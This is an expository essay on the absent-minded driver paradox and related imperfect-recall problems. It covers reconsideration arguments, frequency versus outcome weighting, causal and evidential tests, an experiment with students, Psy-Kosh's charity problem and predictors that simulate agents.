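The agreement disappears if the passenger may hold only one ticket and the seller leaves after a sale. A plan to buy on the road then means buying at the first intersection, which loses $5 on average. Yet a passenger who expects to refuse still calculates a gain of $3.33 and buys. The ticket is then like the offer of 1.5, which the driver can accept only once.

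This also makes it harder than it looks to profit from the driver's change of valuation. Schwarz suggests that a trader could make a sure profit by buying a coin from the driver before the trip and selling it back on the road. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the trader deals in claims to the trip's utility, buying one at the bar for 1.4 and offering one at each exit for 1.5. The driver accepts all these offers. On average, he makes 5/3 visits to exits and pays 2.5 for claims that bring him 8/3, so the trader loses on those sales as well as on the purchase at the bar. The trader could offer a claim only at the first exit, but a driver who knew this would realise from the offer that he was at the first exit, value the claim at 4/3 and refuse it.

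### Forgetting without repetition

A valuation can change in this way even if nobody faces the same choice twice. Aumann and colleagues give a second example, in which a passenger's probability of reaching a particular destination is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 on the road. A $100 prize there is worth $33.33 to him at the start and $50 on the road.

We can build a case with these numbers from three equally likely routes. Route A has a red sign, route B has a blue sign, and route C has a red sign followed by a blue one. When the passenger sees a blue sign, he has forgotten whether he saw a red one. If he sees red, he could be on A or C, and if he sees blue, he could be on B or C. Either way, he is 50% confident that he is on C. No sign appears twice on any route, but on C he sees both signs, so the law of total expectation doesn't apply.

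If he could remember the signs he had passed, he would know he was on B when he saw a blue sign without having seen a red one. The first sign he saw would be red with probability 2/3, leaving him 50% confident that he was on C, and blue with probability 1/3, leaving him certain that he wasn't. His confidence in C would therefore average 1/3, the probability he started with.

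## Arguments for reconsidering a plan, and the replies

So far we have assumed that the driver keeps to his plan, which he values at 4/3 at the bar and 8/5 at an exit. A *reconsideration argument* is an argument that an agent should drop a plan because a calculation she makes while carrying it out favours something else.

The argument is simplest for a driver who has no coin, whose best plan is to continue at every exit. A driver who always continues passes both exits, so when he reaches one he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of 2. If he continues as planned, he gets 1. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, he has no new information and his preferences have not changed, yet he now wants to change his plan.

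### Two versions of the argument

We can set this out in four steps.

1. At an exit, the driver thinks he may be at the second one.
2. Given that uncertainty, leaving has an expected utility of 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from his plan.
3. An agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility by her present probabilities.
4. The driver should therefore leave, although he planned to continue.

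Step 2 can be read in two ways, because always continuing is worth 1 both at the bar and at an exit. In the *level version* of the argument, the driver compares what leaving is worth now with what his plan was worth at the bar. In the *ranking version*, he compares what each option is worth now.

The two versions differ once he has a coin. Suppose his coin tells him to continue with probability 2/3, and at an exit someone offers him another coin that tells him to continue with probability 0.8, to use there and at any later exit. By frequency weighting, he is 60% confident that he is at the first exit.

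| Probability of continuing | Value at the bar | Value at an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.41 |

A driver who reasons by levels switches to the new coin because it is worth 1.41 now, whereas his plan was worth 1.33 when he made it. But he has compared an average over visits with an average over trips, and his old coin is better than the new one on both. The objection to comparing expected utilities across an update therefore applies to him in full.

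This objection doesn't apply to the ranking version of the argument. When the driver without a coin compares 2 with 1, he calculates both figures at the same moment, from the same probabilities and utilities. Leaving would have the higher expected utility even if his utility scale at the exit were unrelated to his scale at the bar. Anyone who thinks he should keep to his plan has to find a different fault in the argument.

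### Three answers at the exit

The problem may lie in his belief about where he is. He thinks the two exits equally likely because he assumes that he would have continued at the first. If he decides to leave, and infers that he would have made the same decision earlier, he must be at the first exit, where leaving brings him 0. Piccione and Rubinstein note that his reasoning then becomes circular, because expecting to continue gives him a reason to leave, and expecting to leave gives him a reason to continue.

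With a coin of the right bias he can escape the circle, but which bias is right depends on what he thinks he is choosing. Let *b* be the probability of continuing at the exit where he is now, and *c* the probability of continuing at the other one. If he is at the first exit and continues, he can expect 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c from the second. If he is already at the second, he can expect 4 − 3b. He visits the second exit *c* times for every visit to the first, so under frequency weighting the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + c). The value of his choice is therefore

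U(b, c) = [b(4 − 3c) + c(4 − 3b)] / (1 + c) = (4b + 4c − 6bc) / (1 + c)

Schwarz derives this formula and traces it to Aumann, Hart and Perry.

Suppose the driver is choosing only what to do at this exit, so *c* stays fixed while *b* varies. Raising *b* then changes the value in proportion to 4 − 6c. If *c* is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should leave for certain. He is willing to continue with the same probability here as he expects to use elsewhere only when *c* is exactly 2/3, which is also the answer at the bar.

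Now suppose he is choosing a coin for this exit and any later one, but holds fixed his belief about where he is. If he had been expecting to continue with probability *q*, a new coin with probability *p* is worth

[(4p − 3p²) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q)

which is highest at p = (4 − 3q)/6. A driver who set out with 2/3 would switch to 1/3, and would value the new coin at 9/5. But if he expected to use 1/3, he would be 75% confident of being at the first exit, and the best coin would be 1/2. The best coin matches the expected one only at 4/9. In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein give the figure for this case as 5/9, once as the chance of leaving and once as the chance of continuing. The derivation shows that 5/9 is the chance of leaving.

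Finally, the driver might take his choice of coin as evidence of what he did at any earlier exit. His belief about where he is then varies with the plan he is considering. Setting both *b* and *c* to *p* gives

U(p, p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

which is highest at √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

| What varies when he compares options | Probability of continuing | Value at an exit | Value at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
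| The present act | 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| The whole plan | 4/9 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| The whole plan and his belief about where he is | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |

The numerator of the last formula, 8p − 6p², is twice the plan's prior expected utility, so it is highest at p = 2/3. The whole formula is highest at 0.53 only because we divide by 1 + p, the number of exits he expects to visit, which depends on the plan. Over 90 trips, a driver who uses 0.53 instead of 2/3 gets about 5 units less utility in total, but his average per visit is higher because he makes about 12 fewer visits to exits.

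The numerator is twice the prior value because the trips with a single visit are worth nothing. If there were also a motel worth 1 at the first exit, the best plan at the bar would be to continue with probability 1/2, but the numerator would be highest at 7/12. Counting the longer trips twice would therefore change the best probability even before we divided.

### Choosing only the present act

*Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper in 1997 with several responses. Most of the responses defended 2/3, but for different reasons.

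Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver reasons differently at the bar and at an exit, but not inconsistently. At an exit, he can decide only what to do there, and he knows that the same reasoning will lead him to the same choice at the other exit. These two requirements give the 2/3 in the first row of the table. *The Absent-Minded Driver* calls a choice that meets both requirements *action-optimal*, and the best plan he could make at the bar is action-optimal.

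Piccione and Rubinstein accept that these assumptions are plausible but see no compelling reason to make them. They ask why the driver, who will face an identical situation later, should treat a change of mind as a single event that tells him nothing about what he will do then.

The disagreement resembles the one over Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist can reply that the driver does learn something about the other exit from his choice, but that tossing a different coin here wouldn't change which coin he tosses there. An evidential decision theorist lets *c* vary with *b*, as in the last row of the table. Under frequency weighting, the two theorists therefore recommend different coins.

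Aumann and his co-authors' test works better for confirming a good plan than for finding one. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. A driver who expects to leave at any exit he reaches knows that he is at the first one. Leaving there brings him 1, while continuing would bring him 0, because he expects to leave at the second exit. Leaving therefore passes the test, although always continuing would bring him 2. Aumann and his co-authors answer that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his choices only before he sets out. This is a fair answer for a driver who has planned well, which is the kind of driver the reconsideration argument is about.

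Schwarz has a more awkward objection. If the driver is sure that he would use the 2/3 coin at the other exit, every coin is worth 8/5 to him at this one. He then has no reason to prefer the 2/3 coin here, and he knows that he would be equally indifferent at the other exit, so it is unclear how he can be sure that he would use it there. He could answer that he remembers his plan and has no reason to depart from it. But then the plan he made at the bar determines what he does, and the calculation at the exit merely gives him no reason to change it.

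Schwarz also claims that no coin passes the test if we put a motel worth 1 at the first exit. This seems to be a slip. The value then changes with *b* in proportion to 3 − 6c, so a fair coin passes. A fair coin is also the best coin at the bar.

The test does fail when the driver has no suitable coin. Neither leaving nor continuing passes in the original case, though continuing is still the better plan. Aumann and his co-authors considered that case uninteresting, but Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is fully present there. They argue that we always judge an agent's rationality relative to the options she has, and using a random device may not be one of them.

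### Splitting the driver in two

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to the description of the problem. He argues that we can and should describe decision problems so that nobody faces the same choice twice in one course of events. He recasts the driver's problem as a game between two agents who want the same thing. Chance decides which of them acts at the first exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both use the same coin, the only equilibrium is again 2/3.

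Gilboa's game shows why the paradox depends on repetition. If the other agent continues with probability *c*, the probability that a given agent has to act is (1 + c)/2, because he acts first half the time and otherwise acts only if his partner continues. Conditioning on having to act gives him the same probabilities as frequency weighting. But it divides the value of every option by the same number, since the probability of having to act depends on his partner's probability of continuing and not on his own. All four conditions from the earlier proof hold for each agent separately, and conditioning can't change how he ranks his options.

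Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would think of the driver as two selves who each take the other's choice as given. They also note that the game between these selves has a second equilibrium, in which one always leaves and the other always continues. The pair gets 0 when the one who leaves acts first and gets home otherwise, for an average of 2. A driver who follows one instruction at both exits cannot average that much.

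### Other limits on what he can change

The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli lets the driver change a little more. At an exit, the driver can revise his present act and what he would do at any later occasion that his original plan would never have led him to. He can't revise what he will do at an occasion that the plan might lead to, because whoever acts there will follow the plan unless told otherwise. As Piccione and Rubinstein report, Battigalli proves that an optimal plan never gives the driver a reason to make such a revision.

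They reply that this suits a team whose members can't communicate, but that people can sometimes pass on an order without the information behind it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them to fire. Similarly, an agent may forget a detailed report but remember what she concluded from it.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern restricts when the driver can revise his plan. If the driver reconsiders only when he first reaches an exit, the whole trip is still ahead of him, so he repeats the calculation from the bar and gets 2/3. But he can't tell when he is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that he might infer it from wanting to change his plan, since he would have changed it at the first opportunity. They then ask what he should infer when he is content with the plan, which he could be at either exit.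 In his paper, Halpern also proposes a richer model in which one can state explicitly what an agent knows about her own strategy.

The economist Barton Lipman describes the calculation that leads to 4/9, in which the driver revises his whole plan at an exit. He thinks there is no single correct way to model how a forgetful agent sees her situation, and he doesn't claim that this calculation is the right one. Piccione and Rubinstein agree, and conclude that the standard model of the problem leaves out facts that the answer depends on.

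The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz reaches much the same verdict as Aumann, Hart and Perry, but with a different argument. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, he accepts that the driver's valuation of his plan changes, but considers the danger that the driver will have reason to abandon it "only apparent". The plan covers both exits, and a driver who may already be at the second may no longer be able to carry out all of it. The driver is therefore not evaluating quite the same thing as he was at the bar.

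Schwarz changes the driver's probabilities instead. Since outcome weighting gives every plan the value it had at the bar, the driver can let his whole plan vary and still arrive at 2/3. The drawback is the odd belief, described earlier, about an untossed coin.

### Confirming or replacing a program

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein offer a new form of the paradox. The driver has a program that calculates the rational probability of continuing. After it produces an answer, he can type Y to accept it, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some stated probability at every exit he reaches. One would expect a driver who trusts the program to type Y whatever the replacement is.

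Suppose the program's answer is 2/3, and the driver believes that he would have typed Y at any earlier exit. Accepting is worth 8/5 to him. By his calculation at the exit, he should prefer any replacement between 0 and 2/3, and the best of them, 1/3, is worth 9/5. The only answer he would always accept is 4/9.

To see what has gone wrong, take the replacement with probability 1/3 and look at each exit separately.

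| Present exit | Probability | Type Y | Type N |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Second | 2/5 | 2 | 3 |

Typing N seems worthwhile because it gains the driver 1 at the second exit. But he gets that gain only if he typed Y at the first exit, and a driver who types N because of this table would have typed N there too. He would then have driven the whole trip with the replacement, which is worth only 1.

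The driver's belief that he typed Y earlier therefore conflicts with the choice he is about to make. He could avoid the conflict if something happened to him at the second exit that didn't happen at the first, but then he could tell the exits apart.

Piccione and Rubinstein admit that 4/9 would fail other tests. Suppose that typing N changes only what the driver does at the present exit. If the program's answer is 4/9, accepting it is worth 1.64, but continuing for certain at this exit seems to be worth 2.15. Piccione and Rubinstein take the conflict between such tests as further evidence that the model is ambiguous. The conflict also shows that there is no special reason to think a rational driver would confirm 4/9.

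### The betting argument for 0.53

One defence of 0.53 starts from the claim that the driver learns something at an exit. Suppose his evening has two periods. In the first he reaches the first exit, and in the second he is either at the second exit or already on the road to the disastrous area. The three destinations and two periods make six possibilities, and he considers the two periods equally likely for each destination. When he sees an exit, he can rule out being on that road. Conditioning on this gives him the same probabilities as frequency weighting, and the best plan given those probabilities is 0.53.

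A driver who doesn't condition in this way will accept bets that together are sure to lose. Suppose he uses the 2/3 coin, so at the bar he is two thirds confident that he will end up at home or the motel. Under outcome weighting, he is just as confident of this at an exit. At the bar, a bookmaker offers him a bet on which he wins 20 if he reaches home or the motel and loses 40 if he ends up in the disastrous area. At every exit, the bookmaker offers him a bet on which he loses 15 if he reaches home or the motel and wins 30 if he ends up in the disastrous area. The driver considers all these bets fair.

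| | Home or motel | Disastrous area |
|---|---|---|
| Bet at the bar | +20 | −40 |
| Bets at exits | −30 | +30 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

He loses 10 whatever happens, because he comes to two exits on the way to home or the motel and so makes the losing bet twice. Under frequency weighting, he would be 80% confident at an exit that he will reach home or the motel. He would then expect to lose 6 on average from the bet there, so he would refuse it. In general, he avoids every sure loss of this kind only if his odds on reaching home or the motel are twice as high at an exit as at the bar.

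The argument supports frequency weighting for bets that the driver settles at every exit, but 0.53 doesn't follow from that. The bookmaker pays or collects at each exit, whereas the driver gets the utility of his trip only once. He could use frequency weighting for the bets and still drive with the 2/3 coin. He could also keep outcome weighting and count the losing bet twice, like the bettor at the checkpoints.

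Conditioning does not justify the change of plan either. In the model with two periods, the probability that he is at an exit is (1 + p)/2, which depends on the coin he uses. This violates the condition that his information be independent of his plan, so his best plan may differ before and after he conditions. The possibility he rules out has zero utility, so the remaining branch contributes all of the plan's prior expected utility, 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3. The maximum moves to p = 0.53 only when he divides this by (1 + p)/2.

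A defender of 0.53 can accept that 2/3 is the better choice for someone at the bar, but argue that the driver shouldn't commit to either number there. If he commits to 2/3, he will regret it at an exit, and if he commits to 0.53, he makes a choice he currently considers worse. The defender concludes that neither commitment is rational and that the driver should wait and use 0.53 on the road. But a driver who does this averages 1.28 per trip, while one who commits to 2/3 averages 1.33. The committed driver's regret at the exit doesn't reflect any loss over a series of trips.

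### Carrying out the plan from the bar

The driver could also decide at the exit without working out how likely he is to be at the first one. He could remember that the 2/3 coin was the best choice when he was at the bar, or work that out again from the same starting point, and then toss that coin. This is *updateless choice*, which means choosing the plan with the highest prior expected utility and following it whatever one observes.

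One might object that this works for the driver only because he has done nothing but wait for an exit. If an agent has already acted on some information, it may seem wrong for her to return to a plan made before she had that information. Suppose another driver first comes to a junction, where a billboard shows the menu at his favourite restaurant. He turns right if he likes the menu, which has probability 1/2, and left otherwise. On either road he will pass exits he can't tell apart.

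The road on the left has the familiar values of 0, 4 and 1. On the right, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 2, and driving past both takes the driver to the restaurant, which is worth 4.

| What he remembers at an exit | Best plan | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Which way he turned | Continue with probability 2/3 on the left, always on the right | 2.67 |
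| Nothing | Always continue | 2.5 |

If he forgets which way he turned, he has to use one instruction on both roads, and he does best to continue every time. If he remembers, continuing every time is a poor choice on the left, where it yields 1 and the 2/3 coin yields 1.33. But in that case it was not his best plan to begin with, because a plan should contain an instruction for each thing he will know when he acts. He can follow a plan that does this as safely after the junction as before it. The objection therefore applies only to a plan that leaves out information he will still have.

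Updateless choice usually agrees with the test that Aumann and his co-authors propose. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan at the outset is action-optimal, meaning that each action is best when the rest of the agent's behaviour is held fixed, provided that each occasion for choice belongs to exactly one group of occasions that the agent can't tell apart. Board drops this assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and finds a counterexample. In such a case, an agent who follows her plan still does best as judged beforehand, but she can't justify each step by holding the rest of her behaviour fixed.

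### An experiment with forgetful drivers

In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan report an experiment with 144 students in Jena that tested whether people actually change their plans. The students saw maps of a road with two exits and a payoff for each destination. For each map, they filled a virtual urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". The computer drew a ball at each exit the driver reached and then put it back, so the urn worked like the driver's coin.

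In the planning stage, the students filled one urn for each of 56 maps, and the computer used it at both exits. In the action stage, each of these maps came up twice among many others, and the students filled a new urn each time. Half the students took part in "induced" sessions, in which the earlier urn applied to the first exit and the later one to the second. The researchers relied on the number of maps to make the students forget which ones they had seen. In the "imposed" sessions, the computer decided at random which urn applied to which exit, so even a student with a perfect memory couldn't have known which exit an urn was for. In half the sessions of each kind, the students also guessed which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

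Ten of the fourteen sets of payoffs made the second exit the most valuable destination, as in the driver's problem. In the action stage, the students chose on average a lower probability of continuing than they had in the planning stage, for all ten sets and in all four versions of the experiment. The probability they chose in the action stage was 69% of the one they had chosen when planning in the induced sessions, and 85% in the imposed sessions. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 35 of the 40 comparisons.

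One set of payoffs was 0, 40 and 10, which are the driver's utilities multiplied by ten. The best plan is therefore to put about 67 "continue" balls in the urn. The table gives the average number the students chose.

| Version | Planning stage | Action stage |
|---|---|---|
| Induced, with bets | 78 | 44 |
| Induced, without bets | 77 | 53 |
| Imposed, with bets | 74 | 69 |
| Imposed, without bets | 80 | 76 |

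The students left more often than they had planned, as we would expect if they found the reconsideration argument persuasive. An agent who held the choice at the other exit fixed, as Aumann, Hart and Perry recommend, would have no reason to do so. The experiment is therefore some evidence against their account as a description of how people behave, but not as advice.

Part of the gap in the induced sessions may have a more ordinary explanation. Students there knew that a map was more likely to be new early in the session, so they could sensibly continue more often at the start and leave more often later. Their choices did shift this way during the session. This explanation can't account for the gap in the imposed sessions, which was much smaller.

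The students' guesses suggest another explanation. In the imposed sessions with bets, students' guesses about which exit they were at were no better than a coin toss. Yet for the payoffs 0, 40 and 10, they put in about 75 "continue" balls when they guessed they were at the first exit, and only 59 when they guessed the second. Levati and colleagues conclude that people sometimes behave as if they knew which exit they had reached. A student who treats her guess as if she knew it was right will leave too often when she guesses "second", even if she has never compared the values of different plans.

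## One decision carried out in several places

The absent-minded driver follows one instruction at two exits, one after the other. People who reason alike can follow one instruction in several places at once, and their calculations can then conflict with their plan even if nobody forgets anything.

Ten people who care about the same charity sit in separate rooms while a donor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random to be a decider, and if tails, he picks nine. He tells each person only whether she is a decider, then asks every decider to say yes or no. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the following donation amounts.

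| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | 100 | 1,000 | 550 |
| All deciders say no | 700 | 700 | 700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing.

The ten can discuss their strategy beforehand, and they should agree to say no. Suppose one of them, Ann, then learns she is a decider. This had probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, so she becomes 90% confident of tails. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, yes seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910. This is more than 700, so she says yes, and every other decider can reason the same way. A similar conflict would arise for any "no" donation between 550 and 910.

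In a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wakes up as one of twenty copies of himself and has to draw conclusions from the colour of his room. Reasoning from one's own existence or location in this way is called *anthropic* reasoning, and some readers blamed it for the conflict. To simplify the puzzle, a commenter with the username Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with twenty people who each draw a marble from a bucket, in *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* The colour of a marble is ordinary evidence, and so is what the donor tells Ann, so we can't resolve the conflict by rejecting anthropic reasoning.

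### Nine claims on one donation

Suppose the ten play twenty rounds, always say yes, and see ten heads and ten tails.

| Coin | Rounds | Deciders | Donation per round | Total over rounds | Total over deciders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tails | 10 | 90 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Both | 20 | 100 | | 11,000 | 91,000 |

The charity gets an average of 550 per round. Ann's figure of 910 is an average over deciders, so it includes each donation of 1,000 nine times, because nine deciders each count the full amount. The driver got 8/5 in much the same way, by averaging over visits instead of trips.

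However, the driver's choice of coin affects how many exits he expects to visit, so the number he divides by depends on his plan. The ten people's answers don't affect the number of deciders, which is 100 over the twenty rounds either way. Dividing both totals by 100 therefore can't be what puts yes ahead, since yes already leads by 91,000 to 70,000 in the totals over deciders.

We can find what Ann has left out by listing the four situations she might be in and what each adds to the prior expected donation.

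| Ann's situation | Probability | All say yes | All say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only decider (heads) | 0.05 | 5 | 35 |
| One of nine deciders (tails) | 0.45 | 450 | 315 |
| Not a decider (heads) | 0.45 | 45 | 315 |
| Not a decider (tails) | 0.05 | 50 | 35 |
| Total | 1 | 550 | 700 |

In the first two rows, yes contributes 455 and no contributes 350. Dividing both by 0.5, the probability that Ann is a decider, gives 910 and 700, so she has conditioned correctly. But she assumes that the others will answer as she does, and if they reason alike, they will also give that answer when she isn't a decider. In those cases, yes contributes 95 and no contributes 350. Relative to no, yes therefore gains 105 in the cases Ann considers and loses 255 in the cases she ignores. The condition of no outside effects fails if we treat her choice as settling everyone's.

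One commenter on the LessWrong post notes that nine of the ten people always guess the coin correctly from what the donor tells them. But after heads, the one person who guesses wrong is the decider.

An outsider who learned the same thing as Ann could be right to say yes. Suppose the outsider opens one of the ten doors at random, sees whether the person inside is a decider, and then answers for everyone. If she finds a decider, she should be 90% confident of tails and say yes. If she doesn't, she can say no. Her plan is worth 0.5 × 910 + 0.5 × 700 = 805. The ten can't copy it, because people who aren't deciders don't get to answer.

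*SUDT*, a post about updateless choice, gives a more extreme case. A coin lands heads with probability 1/1,000. If it lands heads, a million people must each guess how it landed. If it lands tails, only one of them, picked at random, must guess. Any wrong guess is a disaster for everyone. A person who has to guess will be about 99.9% confident of heads, because 1,000 rounds contain, on average, a million people who guess after heads and only 999 who guess after tails. Yet a group that always guesses heads will be right in only one round out of 1,000 on average.

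If all ten people care only about possibilities that are still open, they raise an average of 150 less per round than they could have, which is worse by a standard they all share. Ann could still insist that she should reason this way, and the donation does average 910 over the rounds in which she is a decider and everyone says yes.

### Claiming only a share

Ann can remain 90% confident of tails if she changes how much of the donation she takes credit for. If the deciders divide the credit equally, yes is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110 to her and no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140, so she says no.

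The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a division of this kind to Yudkowsky. *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* contains Yudkowsky's puzzle and the discussion. Yudkowsky had first suspected that his agent was counting the winnings of a varying number of copies, but he dropped this explanation because the conflict remains for an agent who cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. In that version, if the coin landed heads, 18 copies have a say and saying yes creates one paperclip. If it landed tails, two copies have a say and saying yes destroys three paperclips. A copy with a say is 90% confident of heads, so yes seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 paperclips, although beforehand it was worth −1. If each copy counts only its share of the result, as Bostrom suggested, yes is worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, which is negative, as it was beforehand.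 Yudkowsky disliked the suggestion at first.

Dividing the credit seems less arbitrary if the donor draws one decider's answer at random and ignores the rest, instead of donating nothing whenever the nine deciders disagree. Under that rule, saying yes instead of no lowers the donation by 600 if Ann is the only decider (probability 0.1) and raises it by 300 if she is one of nine and the donor draws her answer (probability 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1). On average, she lowers it by 30, the same as the difference between 140 and 110. Each round has five deciders on average, so their effects add up to 150, the difference between 700 and 550.

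Under the original rule, the effect of Ann's answer depends on the other deciders' answers. The table shows the expected donation if she holds their answers fixed.

| | Ann says yes | Ann says no |
|---|---|---|
| Other deciders say yes | 910 | 70 |
| Other deciders say no | 10 | 700 |

If the ten have agreed to say no and Ann expects the others to do so, she should say no too. But if she expects them to say yes, she should say yes. This reasoning supports the best plan once everyone expects it, but it can equally support the worse one.

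### Which probabilities suit which theory

A causal decision theorist holds the other answers fixed because hers can't affect them, while an evidential decision theorist treats her answer as evidence of theirs. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to define two tests for a plan. In both, the agent considers changing what she does on one of several occasions she can't tell apart. In the evidential test, she assumes she would make the same change on all of them, while in the causal test, she assumes she would change only her present act. A plan passes a test if no such change would be an improvement.

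The plan that is best before updating passes the evidential test, and every plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. But a plan can pass the evidential test without being the best, and can pass the causal test without passing the evidential one.

Each test goes with a different way of assigning probabilities to the agent's current location. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* describes how researchers pair causal reasoning with frequency weighting and evidential reasoning with outcome weighting.

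To see why frequency weighting suits the causal test, let P(h) be the prior probability that the agent reaches occasion *h* if she follows her plan, and let G(a, h) be what she would gain by switching to act *a* on that occasion alone. The plan passes if, for every act *a*,

Σₕ P(h) · G(a, h) ≤ 0

Frequency weighting divides each P(h) by the number of occasions she expects under her plan. She holds the plan fixed while she considers a different act, so this number is the same for every act and can't change the result. The sum is also the rate at which the plan's prior expected utility changes as she starts to shift probability towards *a* on every occasion. No small shift can improve the best plan, so it always passes.

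Outcome weighting suits the evidential test for a different reason. It gives each course of events its probability conditional on at least one of the occasions arising. Whether the first occasion arises can't depend on an instruction that she uses only after it arises, so outcome weighting divides the relevant part of every plan's prior value by the same number and doesn't change the order of the plans.

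The next table shows what each combination recommends. It treats the ten people as a single agent who can't tell which of them she is. This affects outcome weighting, which then gives tails a probability of 0.5. Ann, who knows who she is and answers at most once, would give tails a probability of 0.9 on either weighting.

| Location probabilities | Decision theory | Driver's probability of continuing | Deciders' answer |
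|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency weighting | Causal | 2/3 | Whichever they expect |
| Outcome weighting | Evidential | 2/3 | No |
| Frequency weighting | Evidential | 0.53 | Yes |
| Outcome weighting | Causal | 0.74 | Whichever they expect |

The first two combinations allow the best plan in both problems. The third leads the deciders to the figure of 910. The fourth lowers the driver's average only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.32 per trip with a coin that tells him to continue with probability 0.74, but it still rules out his best plan.

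### One acceptable plan or several

With causal reasoning and frequency weighting, the best plan is acceptable but may not be the only acceptable one. Suppose each decider says yes with probability *q*, independently of the others. Three values of *q* pass the causal test.

| Probability of saying yes | Prior expected donation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 700 |
| 0.71 | 160 |
| 1 | 550 |

The middle plan gives the lowest expected donation of any value of *q*. It passes because the graph of the expected donation is level at that point, so a decider who expects the others to follow this plan is indifferent between yes and no.

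With evidential reasoning and outcome weighting, only saying no is acceptable. The evidential test rules out worse plans whenever the agent needs just one instruction, because it then compares the prior values of whole plans. If she needs more than one, a worse plan can pass. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and then chooses again at a second point that she can tell apart from the first. She gets 2 if she goes right both times, 1 if she goes left both times, and 0 otherwise. If she expects to go left at one point, she does best to go left at the other, so going left twice passes both tests, and it would still pass if going right twice gave her a million.

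The same could happen to the ten people if each had her own instruction. In this model, a change in Ann's instruction is not evidence of a change in anyone else's, so a plan in which everyone says yes passes the evidential test too. A philosopher who thinks that people who reason alike provide evidence about each other could reject this model.

The evidential test is also harder to apply. In the causal test, the gain from a change is proportional to the probability the agent shifts, so we need only check what happens if she switches to each act outright. In the evidential test, we have to check every possible coin. If there are opponents, some combination of plans always passes the causal test, but there may be none that passes the evidential test.

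### Choosing beliefs to suit a theory

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that evidential decision theorists need not adopt outcome weighting, because a rule for location probabilities has to make sense as a rule for belief, and working badly with evidential decision theory is no argument against the rule. The post also claims that frequency weighting has its own epistemic justification.

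Ann's case supports the objection. Suppose someone offers her a private ticket for 70 that pays her 100 if the coin landed tails. She is a decider in ten of the twenty rounds, and nine of those are tails, so she gains 20 on average by buying it. If she had lowered her confidence in tails to 50% to give the right answer about the charity, she would refuse the ticket. She does better to believe what her evidence supports and claim responsibility for only a share of the donation.

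Armstrong (2011) also focuses on how agents' choices are connected. His "anthropic decision theory" relies on an agent's beliefs about how her decision is linked to those of other agents, who need not be identical to her. He claims only that agents can gain by following it, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

### Predictors that run simulations

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box if he expects the agent to take only that box. If he predicts by simulating her, she carries out her decision both in the simulation and in front of the real boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines what follows if she can't tell whether she is in the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Taking one box in the simulation causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000,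 while taking one box in reality costs her $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by $499,500, so a causal decision theorist should take one box.

The probabilities matter more if the predictor is less reliable. Suppose he simulates her with probability *s* and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. Cooper and colleagues use *s* = 1/2, which makes him right 75% of the time. Judged beforehand, a plan to take one box gains 1,000,000*s* − 1,000. Under frequency weighting, she is in the simulation with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), so a causal decision theorist calculates a gain of

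(1,000,000s − 1,000) / (1 + s)

This always has the same sign as the gain beforehand. Under outcome weighting, the probability that she is in the simulation is *s*/2. If *s* is 0.0015, the expected gain from taking one box is $500 beforehand, but under outcome weighting she would expect to lose about $249 by doing so.

Another person's choices can depend on the agent's plan in more complicated ways. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, twin sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, each decide whether to cooperate by refusing to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug to erase her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each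 time, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Across both decisions there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so frequency weighting would make Dorothea only 1/7 confident that she is the real one.

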